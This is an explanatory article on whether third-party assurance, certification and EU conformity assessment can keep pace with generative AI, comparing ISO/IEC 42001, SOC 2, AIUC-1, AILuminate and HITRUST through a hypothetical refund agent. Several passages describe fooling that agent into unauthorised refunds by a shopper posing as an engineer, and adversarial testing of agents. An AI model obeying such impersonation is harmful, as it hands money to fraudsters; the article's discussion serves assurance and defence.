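# Can third-party assurance and certification keep pace with generative AI risks?

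## What is third-party AI assurance, and what would keeping pace mean?

In third-party AI assurance, a body independent of both the maker and the customer checks AI systems and the companies that make them, so that others can rely on the result. It takes its methods and most of its vocabulary from older fields such as product testing, financial auditing and information-security certification. Its hardest subject so far is generative AI, which produces text, images or computer code on request and includes the large language models behind chatbots. Customers, insurers and governments want outside checks on whether these systems are safe, meaning that they do no harm in use, and secure, meaning that outsiders cannot steal, tamper with or misuse them.

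Suppose a software company offers a hospital a chatbot that answers patients' questions about their medicines, along with a certificate. The hospital could easily misread that certificate. It may cover the company's procedures, the chatbot, or only the data centre where the chatbot runs, and it may apply to a version that the company has since replaced. Hospitals can also be certified themselves. In June 2026 the Joint Commission, which accredits American hospitals, launched a voluntary certification for the responsible use of AI. According to the law firm Hooper Lundy's bulletin *Joint Commission Launches AI Governance Certification for Health Care* (2026), it covers areas such as governance, data management and staff training, but not individual AI products. A hospital can therefore hold an AI certificate even if no outside party has ever tested its chatbot.

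Banks face the same problem under a regulator's supervision. The Federal Reserve and other US bank regulators have issued joint guidance on outside suppliers. According to a passage reproduced by Prevalent, a vendor of supplier-risk software, a bank may review a supplier's audit reports and certificates. It may also consider whether their scope and results "are relevant to the activity to be performed", which leaves that judgement to the bank.

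### Who does the checking, and what kind of check it is

*Conformity assessment* (2020), the standard vocabulary for this work from the International Organization for Standardization and the International Electrotechnical Commission (ISO/IEC), distinguishes checks by who performs them. In a first-party check, the maker examines its own product, as when the chatbot company runs its own tests. A consultant who acts for the company and under its control still counts as first party. A second-party check comes from someone with a user's interest in the product, such as the hospital, which might try out the chatbot before buying or pay someone else to do so. A third-party check comes from a body that is independent of the provider and has no user's interest in the product.

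Writers on AI use these labels less consistently. *Going pro?* (Groves, Winecoff and Bogen, 2025) reserves "third party" for reviewers who have no contract with the company, so an auditor under contract is a second party. *Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022) includes anyone "ostensibly independent" whom a company engages for an audit. The ISO/IEC definition is based on control, so a fee alone does not determine an auditor's status. The same auditor can therefore be a third party in one document and a second party in another, and a buyer who sees "independent audit" would benefit from asking who chose and paid the auditor.

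People in the field also use several names for the check itself interchangeably, although a hospital can conclude different things from each.

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation | A test of what a model can do or how it tends to behave | A laboratory puts 1,000 questions about drug doses to the chatbot and counts the dangerous answers |
| Audit | A structured examination against stated criteria, ending in a reported conclusion | An auditor examines whether the chatbot company followed its own written safety policy |
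| Attestation | A practitioner's signed opinion on claims that a company's management makes | An accountant signs a SOC 2 report on the company's security controls |
| Certification | An outside body's formal statement that a product, process or organisation meets a published standard, usually for a fixed period | A certification body confirms that the company manages AI risks as a standard requires |
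| Conformity assessment | The procedure for showing whether a product or organisation meets legal or technical requirements, whoever carries it out | A maker of medical software completes the checks that the law demands before sale |

An evaluation produces evidence for someone else to judge. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes evaluation from verification, which checks whether a particular claim is true, such as a company's figure for the computing power it used in training. An audit may use both.

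The meanings of "attestation" and "certification" vary between sources. In the ISO/IEC vocabulary, "attestation" is any formal statement that someone has shown that requirements are met, and certification is attestation by a third party. Groves and colleagues use "certification" for people, such as an auditor who passes a professional examination. Whatever it is called, the assurance "does not, of itself, provide contractual or other legal guarantees", according to ISO/IEC.

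### The chain of trust

The hospital's certificate is worth something only if several organisations that the hospital never deals with have done their work. A standard-setter writes the requirements. An accreditation body confirms that certification bodies are competent and impartial. A certification or audit body examines the developer, which supplies the evidence and keeps running the system afterwards. A customer, an insurer or a regulator then relies on the result, and each party in this chain can fail in a different way.

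A standard can cover too little, and every certificate issued under it then has the same gaps. *ABC's of Conformity Assessment* (Carnahan and Phelps, 2018), a primer from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), gives the example of a coffee pot. If buyers want to know that the pot is electrically safe, a standard for the cord alone is not enough, because the heating element can hurt them too. A chatbot standard that covered the protection of patients' records but not the accuracy of the answers would leave the same kind of gap. New York City's 2021 law requiring audits of AI hiring tools also seems to have been too narrow to change much about how employers behave, according to the Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026).

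Accrediting auditors shifts the question of trust to the accreditation bodies without settling it. As Carnahan and Phelps explain, these bodies declare their own compliance with the standard that applies to them. The further safeguard is peer assessment, in which staff from similar bodies examine one another. Accreditation for auditors of frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose models, is still largely a proposal. Brundage and colleagues want an accreditation programme for these auditors and an "auditor of auditors" modelled on the American board that oversees accounting firms. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) contains a similar plan, on the ground that safety claims about AI still rest entirely on companies' own evaluations or on assessors that the companies select.

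The certification or audit body may see too little, go easy on a client or measure the wrong thing. Even public bodies with no client to please can measure the wrong thing. For years NIST regularly tested face-recognition products without measuring differences between demographic groups. As a result, according to Raji and colleagues, it missed that Asian and African American people were up to 100 times more likely than white men to be falsely identified.

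Developers can show the auditor only what makes the system look good, change the system after the audit, or advertise more than the result supports. Clearview AI, a face-recognition company, said its product was "100% accurate across all demographic groups" according to a method it attributed to the American Civil Liberties Union. Raji and colleagues point out that this figure was irrelevant to the lawsuits over how the company had collected its photographs.

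The relying party can misinterpret an assurance result even when everyone before it has done their work well. For example, a hospital might mistake a statement about a company for a statement about a product, or an insurer might price a policy based on a certificate whose scope excludes the harm the policy covers.

### Why a chatbot is harder to certify than a kettle

Generative AI lacks most of the features that make a kettle or a company's accounts easier to check. A kettle does one job, its maker specified how it should do it, and the kettle in the kitchen matches the one the laboratory tested. A company's accounts are more complicated, but the auditor has detailed rules to apply and examines a financial year that is over.

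People may use the same general-purpose model to draft a discharge letter and to repair a payroll program, and a good result in one use may not carry over to the other. A standard for kettles can list nearly everything that matters about them, but no comparable list exists for such a model. Groves and colleagues conclude that generative systems will need their own assurance methods because they have so many different downstream uses.

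A developer trains a generative AI model by adjusting a vast number of numerical parameters until the output is good enough, without specifying how the model should respond to each request. Engineers cannot simply read off from those parameters what the model will do with a new question, so testers have to infer it from samples of its behaviour. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) says it "remains notoriously difficult to construct evaluations" that reliably measure what the assessor has in mind.

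Chatbots also usually choose their words partly at random, so the same question can get a sound answer one time and a harmful one the next. Even many tests without a harmful answer can't rule out a low rate of harm. If a chatbot gives a harmful answer with probability *p*, the chance of seeing none in *n* independent tests is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Setting that chance at 5% gives a *p* of about 3/*n*. After 1,000 tests with no harmful answers, the tester can say with 95% confidence only that the rate is below about 0.3%, which still allows up to about 300 harmful answers in 100,000 conversations. This bound also assumes that the test questions resemble what patients really ask, so it doesn't apply to attackers, who will ask different questions.

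The developer may also update the model, the software around it or the instructions it runs under, and users find new things to do with it. Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate audit conclusion may become misleading in some respects within days or weeks. They want auditors to attach validity conditions, which are facts about the system that must stay true for the conclusion to hold. One might be that the company has not replaced the model or switched off a safety filter. If a key condition fails, the conclusion should lapse automatically.

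Finally, the chatbot is the work of several firms. One company trained the underlying model, another built the product on top of it, a third may host it, and the hospital connects it to its own records. The certificate may cover only the product company's work. Brundage and colleagues argue that an audit of a company that builds on another firm's model is fully credible only if that model has been audited too.

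These difficulties are smaller for simpler AI. *Mind the Gap*, from CISAC, a security research centre at Stanford University, concludes that some assurance methods already suit narrow applications and the organisational processes around them, but that methods for large language models are still at a very early stage.

### What keeping pace would mean

Researchers foresaw some of the difficulties of auditing AI before chatbots were common. In *Ethics-Based Auditing to Develop Trustworthy AI*, Mökander and Floridi (2021) argued that auditing should be continuous and listed 16 constraints on it. These included the poor match between step-by-step compliance procedures and agile software development, in which programmers release small changes all the time; tests that may not reflect real-world behaviour; and a lack of clarity about "who audits whom". A year later, Raji and colleagues surveyed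 audit systems in finance, environmental protection, health and other fields, and identified what an AI audit system would need, including independence in how auditors are selected and paid, access to data and systems, and clear standards. They doubted that audits alone would make anyone accountable. By late 2026, auditing had become part of state law and company commitments. Three American states had laid the legal foundation for audits of frontier models, according to the Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*. Six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, had agreed to hire external auditors by 31 December, according to Stan's *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (2026).

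Whether assurance can "keep pace" depends on what one sets against what, and three comparisons cover most of the ground.

Keeping pace depends partly on how fast standard-setters revise their standards compared with how fast capabilities change. Carnahan and Phelps quote an older ISO/IEC guide that calls for revision "as necessary to keep pace with the state of the art". The first edition of the ISO/IEC vocabulary came out in 2004, and the second came out sixteen years later. Definitions can probably wait that long, but tests of frontier models cannot, since by Brundage and colleagues' definition a model is "frontier" only while its performance is no more than a year behind the best.

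Still, a standard need not change every time a model does. The NIST primer contrasts a rule that a water pipe must withstand a given pressure with a rule that it must be copper of a given gauge. Only the pressure rule still works if the material changes. Likewise, a requirement that a chatbot give no dangerous advice on doses could stay the same across many models, though the questions used to test it might need replacing within months. Requirements on a company's procedures may last longer still, but the hospital learns less from them about the chatbot's answers. On this view, standards keep pace if current tests cover a new capability by the time customers are using it.

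Assurance keeps pace when auditors retest a system before newly found weaknesses cause harm. A certificate that has already been issued does not change when someone publishes a new way to get harmful answers out of chatbots. Certification bodies call their repeat checks surveillance. If these happen once a year, a weakness discovered on a random day waits six months on average for the next check. Brundage and colleagues propose matching reviews to how fast things change, with periodic deep reviews for slow-moving matters such as governance, a fresh review after a major release or serious incident, and automated monitoring for whatever changes from day to day.

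And how fast does demand for audits grow, against the supply of competent auditors? A law or a pledge can create demand on a fixed date, but it cannot create the people. Curi (2026), in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops*, reported that some evaluators had come under attack for their close ties to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement, so skill is not the only thing in question. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, argues that an audit team needs a counterpart for every role in the development team, according to Krywko, in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*

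The supply of competent auditors is hard to measure. The 15 practitioners and experts whom Groves and colleagues interviewed broadly agreed that an assurance professional needs technical knowledge, legal fluency and risk management experience, but they disagreed about how much of each and how to apply it. Until the field settles this, a rise in completed audits could mean either more competent auditors or lower standards. Brundage and colleagues want AI companies, philanthropists, investors and insurers to pay for public analysis of both the quality and quantity of audits.

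## How is an AI certificate produced, and what does it certify?

A company that wants outside assurance for an AI product can choose among several schemes, which examine quite different things. Ostrel, a company invented for this example, sells online shops a customer-service agent, which is software that uses a language model to take actions as well as write text. The agent reads a shopper's message, looks up the order, writes a reply and can refund up to $200 without human approval. Ostrel rents the underlying model from a larger developer, switches to a newer one about every three months and rewrites the agent's instructions most weeks.

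A retailer is considering buying the agent, but worries that a shopper could talk the agent into refunding an order that never existed. Ostrel could offer a certificate under ISO/IEC 42001, a SOC 2 report or an AIUC-1 certificate, but only AIUC-1 requires someone outside Ostrel to try to trick the agent.

### ISO/IEC 42001: how the company manages AI

ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, is a management-system standard. It sets requirements for how an organisation runs its AI work, but not for how well any product performs. It is structured like ISO's older standards for quality and information security. Ostrel's senior managers must adopt an AI policy and assign responsibilities. The company must assess its AI risks, decide what to do about each, and consider how its systems could affect individuals and society. It also needs competent staff, records, internal audits, regular management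 reviews and a way to correct problems. An annex lists 38 controls on matters such as data quality and suppliers, and Ostrel must justify in writing any it leaves out.

The work starts with scoping. According to the Cloud Security Alliance's *What to Expect in the ISO 42001 Certification Process*, a company first determines its role, such as whether it provides, produces or uses AI. Ostrel has more than one role, since it buys a model and sells an agent. Ostrel also decides which parts of its business to include. If it certifies only the team that builds the agent, the certificate will not cover the staff who set up the agent for each shop, whose mistakes could let a false refund through.

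An outside certification body then audits Ostrel in two stages. In Stage 1, the auditors read Ostrel's documents and check the design of its management system. In Stage 2, they check whether the system works in practice by interviewing staff and sampling records. For example, they might pick three model changes from the past year and ask to see the risk assessment for each. Ostrel must correct any serious failing before it can be certified, and someone at the certification body who took no part in the audit decides whether to grant the certificate. The certificate lasts three years, with a smaller surveillance audit each year and a full audit before renewal.

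At its current pace, Ostrel would use about a dozen models and 150 versions of the agent's instructions in those three years. The certificate could stay accurate throughout because it contains so little information about any particular model or version.

A certified company could still ship an unsafe agent. Suppose Ostrel identifies false refunds as a risk and decides to tolerate one wrong refund in every hundred requests. Before each release, its staff write 200 test requests, all in the tone of honest shoppers, and the agent gets one wrong. A manager compares the result with the limit and approves the release, although the agent gives the money to any shopper who claims to be an Ostrel engineer checking the refund system. The auditors later find a risk assessment, a limit, a test, a result within the limit and a signature.

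A good auditor might ask why nobody had tried a dishonest request, particularly if Ostrel's own risk assessment mentions fraud. But ISO/IEC 42001 specifies neither the attacks to try nor a maximum failure rate, so the auditor has little basis for objecting when a company sets itself an easy test and passes it.

The retailer can conclude from the certificate that, at the last audit, Ostrel had a working system for identifying and handling AI risks within the stated scope. It can also expect that someone at Ostrel is responsible for the agent and that there is a procedure for finding out why a bad refund happened. The certificate does not establish that the agent is hard to fool, or that Ostrel's tolerance for wrong refunds is close to the retailer's own.

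The value of the certificate also depends on who issued it. ISO/IEC 42006, published in July 2025, sets requirements for the bodies that certify companies to ISO/IEC 42001. These add to ISO/IEC 17021-1, the general standard for bodies that certify management systems (ISO, 2025). Certifiers' staff need specific competence criteria because this is a new market, according to the British edition's catalogue page, *BS ISO/IEC 42006:2025* (BSI, 2025). National accreditation bodies, such as ANAB in the United States and UKAS in Britain, check certifiers against these standards. Accreditation is voluntary in most places, so the retailer should look for the accreditation body's mark on the certificate.

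### SOC 2: an accountant's opinion on controls

American business customers routinely ask their software suppliers for a SOC 2 report. The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA) writes the criteria for these reports. Licensed independent accountants use the criteria to assess an organisation's controls over its information systems (Umesh, 2026, *AICPA seeks feedback on proposed SOC 2 criteria update*). Ostrel's managers describe their system and assert that its controls meet the criteria, and the accountant's attestation covers those assertions.

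Ostrel chooses much of the scope of its SOC 2 report. Every SOC 2 report covers security, but the company can choose whether to add availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy. It also chooses between two types of report. In a Type 1 report, the accountant considers whether the controls are suitably designed on a given date. The retailer should ask for a Type 2 report, which also covers whether the controls worked over a period, often between three months and a year.

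One of Ostrel's controls might require a second engineer to approve every change to the agent's instructions. Ostrel made about 50 such changes last year. The accountant might pick 25 and ask for each approval record. If two changes went live without approval, the report lists both exceptions, and the accountant judges whether they are serious enough to qualify the opinion. In this respect the retailer learns more than it would from an ISO certificate, which is usually a page or two long and doesn't list the auditors' tests.

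But the accountant has checked only that someone approved the new instructions. Those instructions may have made the agent much easier to fool, and the engineer who approved them may not have noticed. If Ostrel had included processing integrity, which concerns whether a system's processing is complete, accurate and authorised, the accountant might also have tested the $200 limit on refunds. The criteria are general enough for a company to describe AI-specific controls and have an accountant test them, but they don't require it to.

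These criteria date from 2017, and the AICPA did not write them with generative AI in mind. It last revised the accompanying guidance in 2022, the year ChatGPT appeared. In October 2026 it proposed an update to the criteria, which is open for public comment until 15 January 2027 (O'Bannon, 2026, *AICPA Proposes Update of SOC 2 Trust Services Criteria*). Any report the retailer receives this winter will be based on the existing criteria.

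Some accounting firms offer a separate engagement to fill the gap. In *AI Accuracy*, Sensiba, which also does SOC 2 work, describes an "agreed-upon procedures" report on AI. The client and the accountant agree on particular checks, such as comparing 500 of the agent's refund decisions with the retailer's policy. The accountant reports the findings without giving an overall opinion, so the retailer has to judge whether the checks were the right ones and whether the results are good enough.

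A SOC 2 report has no expiry date, and nobody carries out surveillance between reports. If Ostrel's report covers January to December and the retailer reads it the following June, the report contains no evidence about the last six months, during which Ostrel has changed the model twice. Suppliers often bridge this gap with a letter from their own management, which is a first-party statement. The retailer can conclude from the report itself only that particular controls worked, with the listed exceptions, from January to December.

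### AIUC-1: tests of the agent itself

The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), an American start-up, created the AIUC-1 standard. The company became publicly known in July 2025, with $15 million from investors and a plan to build insurance, audits and certification for AI agents (Fortune, 2025). The July 2026 release of the standard has 51 requirements in force. AIUC reproduced them in its *Response to Consultation*, submitted that month to the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system.

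Ostrel first chooses which agent to submit. The Cloud Security Alliance, which helped develop AIUC-1, advises companies with several agents to start with the riskiest. AIUC's staff then look for gaps between Ostrel's practices and the requirements, and help Ostrel close them. Testing and an audit follow. Most companies finish the whole process in about four to eight weeks.

AIUC's submission gives an example very close to the retailer's worry, in which an agent attempts an unauthorised refund. The company would have to show how it restricts the agent to approved tools, limits the size or number of transactions and records each use of a tool. As a supplementary control, it could also require a person to approve sensitive actions. A tester then tries to make the agent take unauthorised actions, reach restricted data and make decisions beyond its remit. In Ostrel's case, the tester might well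 pose as the engineer checking the refund system.

According to Schellman (2026), the first firm that AIUC accredited as an auditor, AIUC runs the technical tests, which involve thousands of hostile scenarios drawn from real incidents, and issues the certificate. The auditor collects the other evidence and writes the report. Sensiba, which has provisional accreditation, says that an auditor must review the agent's production code, configuration and logs, so the auditor does more than read policies.

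Fin's *AIUC-1 Certification*, a guide from a company that sells customer-service agents, says the certificate is valid for 12 months, and AIUC's own submission also mentions an annual reassessment. Between audits, outside experts must test the agent at least every three months for harmful answers, answers outside its scope, invented facts, misuse of tools and any other risks the company has identified. AIUC also expects tests with hostile inputs at least quarterly. Whether that is often enough depends on how fast the agent and the attacks on it change.

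AIUC revises its AIUC-1 standard every quarter, far more often than ISO revises its standards. In early 2026, for example, it merged two requirements into others. Two agents with valid certificates may therefore have met different requirements, so a retailer comparing them needs to know which release each audit used.

The amount of testing varies widely. ElevenLabs, a voice-AI company, reports that its agents went through 5,835 tests in 14 risk categories, while KPMG (2026) mentions more than 900 for a product of its own. These are different products, and the smaller number may have been enough. But rare failures take many tests to find. If ElevenLabs's tests were spread evenly, each category would get about 417. As with the hospital's chatbot, a clean result would not rule out rare failures, and the true failure rate in a category could still be as high as 0.7%. At that rate, an agent that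 handles 10,000 refund requests a month would make about 70 wrong decisions.

Some requirements that a retailer might take for granted are optional, including monitoring the agent across its risk categories, flagging high-risk outputs for human review, and giving users a way to stop or redirect the agent. Others can be met with documentation alone. For instance, to guard against use of the agent in cyberattacks, a company must "implement or document guardrails". In *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, cybersecurity executive Zeltser therefore advises buyers to look closely at the tests behind the safety and society requirements. Zeltser also points out that AIUC-1 does not define "AI agent", so the vendor decides what counts as one and which of its tools and data flows the audit will cover.

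If all goes well, the retailer may conclude that testers attacked a particular version of Ostrel's agent within the last few months and that AIUC found the results acceptable. That is much closer to what the retailer wanted to know than anything in the other two documents. It should still ask for the latest quarterly results, as Zeltser recommends, because the certificate reflects only the annual audit.

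The retailer also has to compare the agent AIUC tested with the one it would use. If it connects the agent to its own payment system and raises the refund limit to $1,000, the test results no longer reflect its situation very well. In its submission, AIUC listed changes that should lead a bank to reassess an AI system, including a new model, new instructions, a new tool and greater authority over transactions. Ostrel makes at least one such change most weeks. AIUC suggests retesting only what a change could have affected. This takes less work than repeating every test, but someone has to determine what the change could have affected. That can be difficult with a language model, because a new sentence about delivery times in its instructions may alter how the agent handles refunds.

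In October 2026 the AICPA and AIUC announced a joint offering, which they describe as the first comprehensive, independent review of the business risk from AI systems and agents (Bramwell, 2026, *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification*). It combines a SOC 2 examination with AIUC-1, according to *AICPA's New AI Assurance (SOC 2 + AIUC-1)*, a guide for accountants (The Professions Cloud, 2026). The two parts complement each other fairly well. The retailer could learn from the SOC 2 part whether Ostrel's engineers approved changes properly over the year, and from the AIUC-1 part whether the agent withstood attacks on the days it was tested. But if Ostrel properly approved a change last week that made the agent easier to fool, the retailer would not learn of the weakness from either part until the next test.

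### A benchmark label and a set of security controls

Ostrel could also use a benchmark, which grades a model's behaviour without auditing the company. AILuminate, from the industry consortium MLCommons, tests a model with more than 24,000 prompts in twelve categories of hazard. Developers don't see the prompts in advance or the model that assesses the answers, so they can't simply train for the test, according to insideHPC's *MLCommons Launches LLM Safety Benchmark* (2024). MLCommons (2026) sets out plans to turn the benchmark into an assurance programme. Developers could take practice tests as they adjust a model and official tests for a verified result, and a risk label would present the findings to buyers.

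A label of this kind would make it easy to compare the models that Ostrel might rent, but it would help less with false refunds. MLCommons' *What is the AILuminate benchmark?* acknowledges that the assessment of answers is uncertain and that the test covers only single exchanges. A dishonest shopper may need five or six messages to persuade the agent to issue a refund. The damage comes from that refund, which a test of written answers doesn't measure.

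HITRUST, an American certification company with roots in health care, starts from security controls instead. Its AI security certification adds up to 44 AI-specific controls to one of its ordinary security assessments. A HITRUST-approved assessor tests whether the controls are in place, and HITRUST reviews the work and issues the certificate. Ostrel might choose this route if its customers were hospitals that already knew HITRUST. They would learn from the certificate how well Ostrel protects the model and its data from intruders, but little about whether the agent gives sound answers to ordinary users.

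| | ISO/IEC 42001 | SOC 2 (Type 2) | AIUC-1 | AILuminate | HITRUST AI security |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| What the assessor examines | The company's system for managing AI | Controls over the company's information systems | A named agent and the controls around it | A model's answers to set prompts | Security controls around an AI system |
| Kind of evidence | Documents, interviews, sampled records | Management's description, tests of controls | Attack tests, code, configuration, logs, policies | Graded answers to hidden prompts | Tests of controls |
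| Who accredits the assessor | National accreditation bodies | State boards license the accountants | AIUC | MLCommons runs the scheme itself | HITRUST |
| Validity | 3 years | No expiry date; covers a past period | 12 months | Applies to the version tested | 1 or 2 years |
| Retest interval | Surveillance audit every year | Usually a new report every year | Tests at least every 3 months, audit every year | Developer can test before and after launch | At renewal, with an interim check in the 2-year version |
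| What stays outside scope | How well any product behaves | Whether the agent's decisions are sound | Other agents; tools and settings that the buyer adds | Long conversations and actions | Most errors and harms unrelated to security |

### One company in several roles

The main objection to AIUC-1 is that AIUC writes the standard, accredits the auditors, runs the technical tests, issues the certificates and sells insurance for the agents it has certified. Zeltser calls this the most consequential question about the scheme and cites Zack Korman's argument that it creates conflicts of interest at every step. If AIUC fails Ostrel's agent, it may lose a certification client and an insurance customer. The auditors are in a weak position to object because they need AIUC's accreditation to do this work and the vendor chooses which of them to hire.

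AIUC's help with closing gaps adds to the problem, because AIUC then judges repairs its own staff advised on. For this reason, ISO/IEC 17021-1 forbids certification bodies to consult on the management systems they certify. BSI's *AIUC Agentic AI Certification* advertises AIUC certification alongside BSI's ISO/IEC 42001 work. Accreditation bodies in three countries accredit BSI for the ISO work, but only AIUC accredits auditors for AIUC-1.

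Zeltser compares the arrangement to credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, when bond issuers paid the agencies that rated their bonds. AIUC's founders reply that insurance gives them a reason to be strict, because AIUC would bear losses on the agents it certified. Rating agencies did not have to pay when bonds they had rated highly defaulted.

This is a good reply if AIUC bears the losses. But according to *AIUC-1 Explained*, a post by Mindgard, which sells AI security testing, AIUC earns a commission on policies from a partner insurer. If so, the partner bears the losses first. AIUC would still suffer if the partner lost money and ended the arrangement, but that could take years, and AIUC would earn commission on every new policy in the meantime. The incentive also applies only to harms the policies cover. For example, a shopper who gets bad advice from Ostrel's agent and never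 complains costs the insurer nothing.

AIUC can point to some outside checks. It developed the standard with MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation, and the Cloud Security Alliance, and more than 250 corporate security leaders belong to its consortium, according to Sensiba. Much of AIUC's arrangement has a precedent in HITRUST, which also writes its own requirements, approves its assessors and issues its certificates. In its submission to the Financial Stability Board, AIUC disclosed its commercial interest and warned that reliance on a few assurance providers could become "a source of correlated false confidence".

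None of this gives anyone the power to overrule AIUC. An independent accreditation body could have that power. Without one, AIUC could publish how many agents fail their quarterly tests, how many certificates it has withdrawn, and whether certified agents lead to fewer insurance claims than others. Buyers could then judge how strict AIUC is.

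## How does European conformity assessment work for AI, and why was it postponed?

In the European Union, public authorities can overrule some certifiers. Each notified body, the kind of organisation that checks lifts or medical devices before sale, needs a designation from an EU member state, which can suspend or withdraw it if the work is poor. The EU's AI Act of 2024 extends this system to AI, but very little generative AI will need a notified body's assessment, and the rules requiring it don't apply yet.

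### From legal requirement to CE mark

The Act follows the same method as the product law behind the CE mark on goods such as kettles. Legislators first set general requirements, without numerical thresholds, for high-risk AI systems, meaning those whose use could seriously harm people's health, safety or fundamental rights. These systems need risk management, suitable data, technical documentation, logs, instructions, human oversight, and an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity.

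The European Commission asks CEN and CENELEC, two private associations of national standards bodies, to write a standard that details the law's requirements. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the Commission then reviews whether the text accurately reflects the law and, if it does, submits a reference for the EU's Official Journal. After that, a company that follows this harmonised standard has a presumption of conformity, which means authorities must assume that its system meets the requirements the standard covers unless they can show otherwise. Companies may instead prove compliance in their own way, which is usually harder.

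After the assessment, the company signs a declaration of conformity, adds the CE mark and can sell the system throughout the EU. It must keep monitoring the system in use. National market surveillance authorities may later demand documents, run tests or order the system off the market.

A CE mark therefore doesn't show that anyone outside the company has examined the product. If a notified body took part, its identification number appears beside the mark. Without a number, the buyer is relying on the company's own claim that the product complies, and on the threat of a fine if it doesn't.

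### Which systems need an outside assessor

Ostrel's refund agent is not high-risk under the Act because customer service falls into neither of the two high-risk groups. The first group, which lawyers call stand-alone systems, consists of systems used in one of the eight areas in Annex III, which include employment, education and law enforcement. The second group, embedded systems, consists of AI that is a regulated product, or a safety component of one, for which existing law requires third-party assessment. Ostrel must tell shoppers that they are dealing with a machine, but nobody has to assess the agent before sale.

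For high-risk systems, the route depends on the provision reproduced in the European Commission's *Article 43*, which legislators partly amended in July 2026.

| High-risk system | Assessment before sale | Role of a notified body |
|---|---|---|
| Stand-alone, biometric: remote identification, categorisation, emotion recognition | Internal control (Annex VI) or outside assessment (Annex VII) | Compulsory unless the provider has fully applied harmonised standards or the Commission's own "common specifications" |
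| Stand-alone, the other seven areas | Internal control (Annex VI) | None |
| Embedded in a regulated product | The procedure in that product's own law | Whatever that law requires |

Suppose Ostrel launches a second product, which reads job applications and ranks the candidates. The European Commission's *AI Act* lists CV-sorting software as a high-risk use, and employment is among the seven areas without a notified body. Ostrel therefore follows Annex VI, reproduced in *Annex 6 Conformity Assessment Procedure Based on Internal Control* by the law firm Mishcon de Reya. Ostrel verifies that its quality management system complies with the Act, uses its own technical documentation to judge whether the tool meets the requirements, and checks that its design process and monitoring match that documentation. If Ostrel finds that the tool ranks women slightly lower for engineering jobs and considers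 the gap tolerable, no outsider reviews that judgement before sale. An authority might review it later, perhaps after a complaint, but rejected applicants rarely know how a tool ranked the others.

Now suppose Ostrel gives its refund agent a voice and a feature that infers from callers' tone whether they are angry. That is emotion recognition, which the Act largely bans in workplaces and schools and treats as high-risk elsewhere. Ostrel must go to a notified body unless it has applied harmonised standards or common specifications that cover the requirements. The body assesses Ostrel's quality management system and technical documentation. It can examine training data, run its own tests if Ostrel's don't satisfy it and, as a last resort, ask for access to the trained model. Its certificate lasts up to four years, with periodic audits. Without emotion recognition, the agent would not need this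 assessment, even though it can give away a retailer's money.

The hospital chatbot that answers questions about medicines could be assessed by an outside body through the embedded route. If its maker intends it to recommend doses for individual patients, it would probably count as a medical device of a class that needs a notified body, which would check the AI Act's requirements as part of the device assessment. If the maker intends it only to repeat what is in the package leaflet, it may fall outside device law, and so outside the high-risk rules, even though patients might ask it the same questions.

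Even an embedded system doesn't always need a notified body, because some product laws let a manufacturer assess its own product if it follows harmonised standards. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (European Parliament and Council, 2026), which amended the AI Act, still lets a manufacturer choose this option for a product containing high-risk AI, but only if it has also applied harmonised standards or common specifications that cover all the Act's requirements for the AI.

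The same regulation lists codes that define what each notified body may assess. Eleven codes cover product laws and only three cover stand-alone systems, all of them biometric. Other codes cover the underlying technology, including one for generative AI and one for emerging technologies such as AI agents, so legislators expect notified bodies to encounter generative AI inside these products.

According to the original Act's preamble, the stand-alone group is so small because professional certifiers had little experience with this kind of risk, so third-party assessment should start narrowly. The Commission can extend Annex VII to the other seven areas, but it must first consider how well internal control is working and whether notified bodies have the capacity. A shortage of assessors could therefore keep self-assessment in place even if it was working badly.

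### When the supplier changes the model

A high-risk system must go through conformity assessment again after a "substantial modification". The Act defines this as a change after sale that the provider did not plan for in the original assessment and that either affects compliance or alters the system's intended purpose. For systems that continue to learn after sale, Article 43 explicitly exempts changes that the provider determined in advance and described in the technical documentation.

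Ostrel's applicant-ranking tool runs on a rented model, which its supplier replaces every three months. The exception for learning systems fits this case poorly, because the tool changes when its most important component is replaced, not through learning. Ostrel would do better to rely on the general definition, under which a planned change is not a substantial modification.

Ostrel could plan for new models by writing a test into its documentation. Each new model must rank the same 2,000 past applications, and Ostrel will install it only if accuracy stays above a stated level and the gap between men and women stays below another. If the spring model passes, Ostrel keeps the results and installs the model without a new assessment. If the summer model fails on the gap, Ostrel must keep the old model, correct the problem or treat the change as one it had not planned for. If the supplier alters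 the model in autumn without changing its name and Ostrel doesn't run the test, the tool may stop complying without anyone knowing.

The Act doesn't set a minimum level of detail for such a plan, though a plan saying only that Ostrel will install whatever its supplier releases would defeat the purpose of the rule. In practice, Ostrel decides whether its own plan covers the change, and if it doesn't, Ostrel also carries out the new assessment. Whether a change was planned matters much more for the voice agent, because an unplanned change there requires another assessment by a notified body. That gives companies a good reason to write careful plans, and perhaps also to put off improvements.

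Ostrel also depends on its supplier for information. Under the amended Act, the two must agree in writing on the information, technical access and help that Ostrel needs to comply, and either can be fined for failing to do so. The agreement would obviously include notice of model changes. A company that turns somebody else's ordinary AI system into a high-risk one may get less information. If a retailer starts using a general chatbot to rank job applicants, the retailer legally becomes the provider. The chatbot's maker would normally have to cooperate, for instance by disclosing known failure modes. But the European Parliament and Council exempted makers who have clearly specified that their system is not to be changed into a high-risk one, and one line in the terms of use may be enough to do that.

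### What applies to general-purpose models

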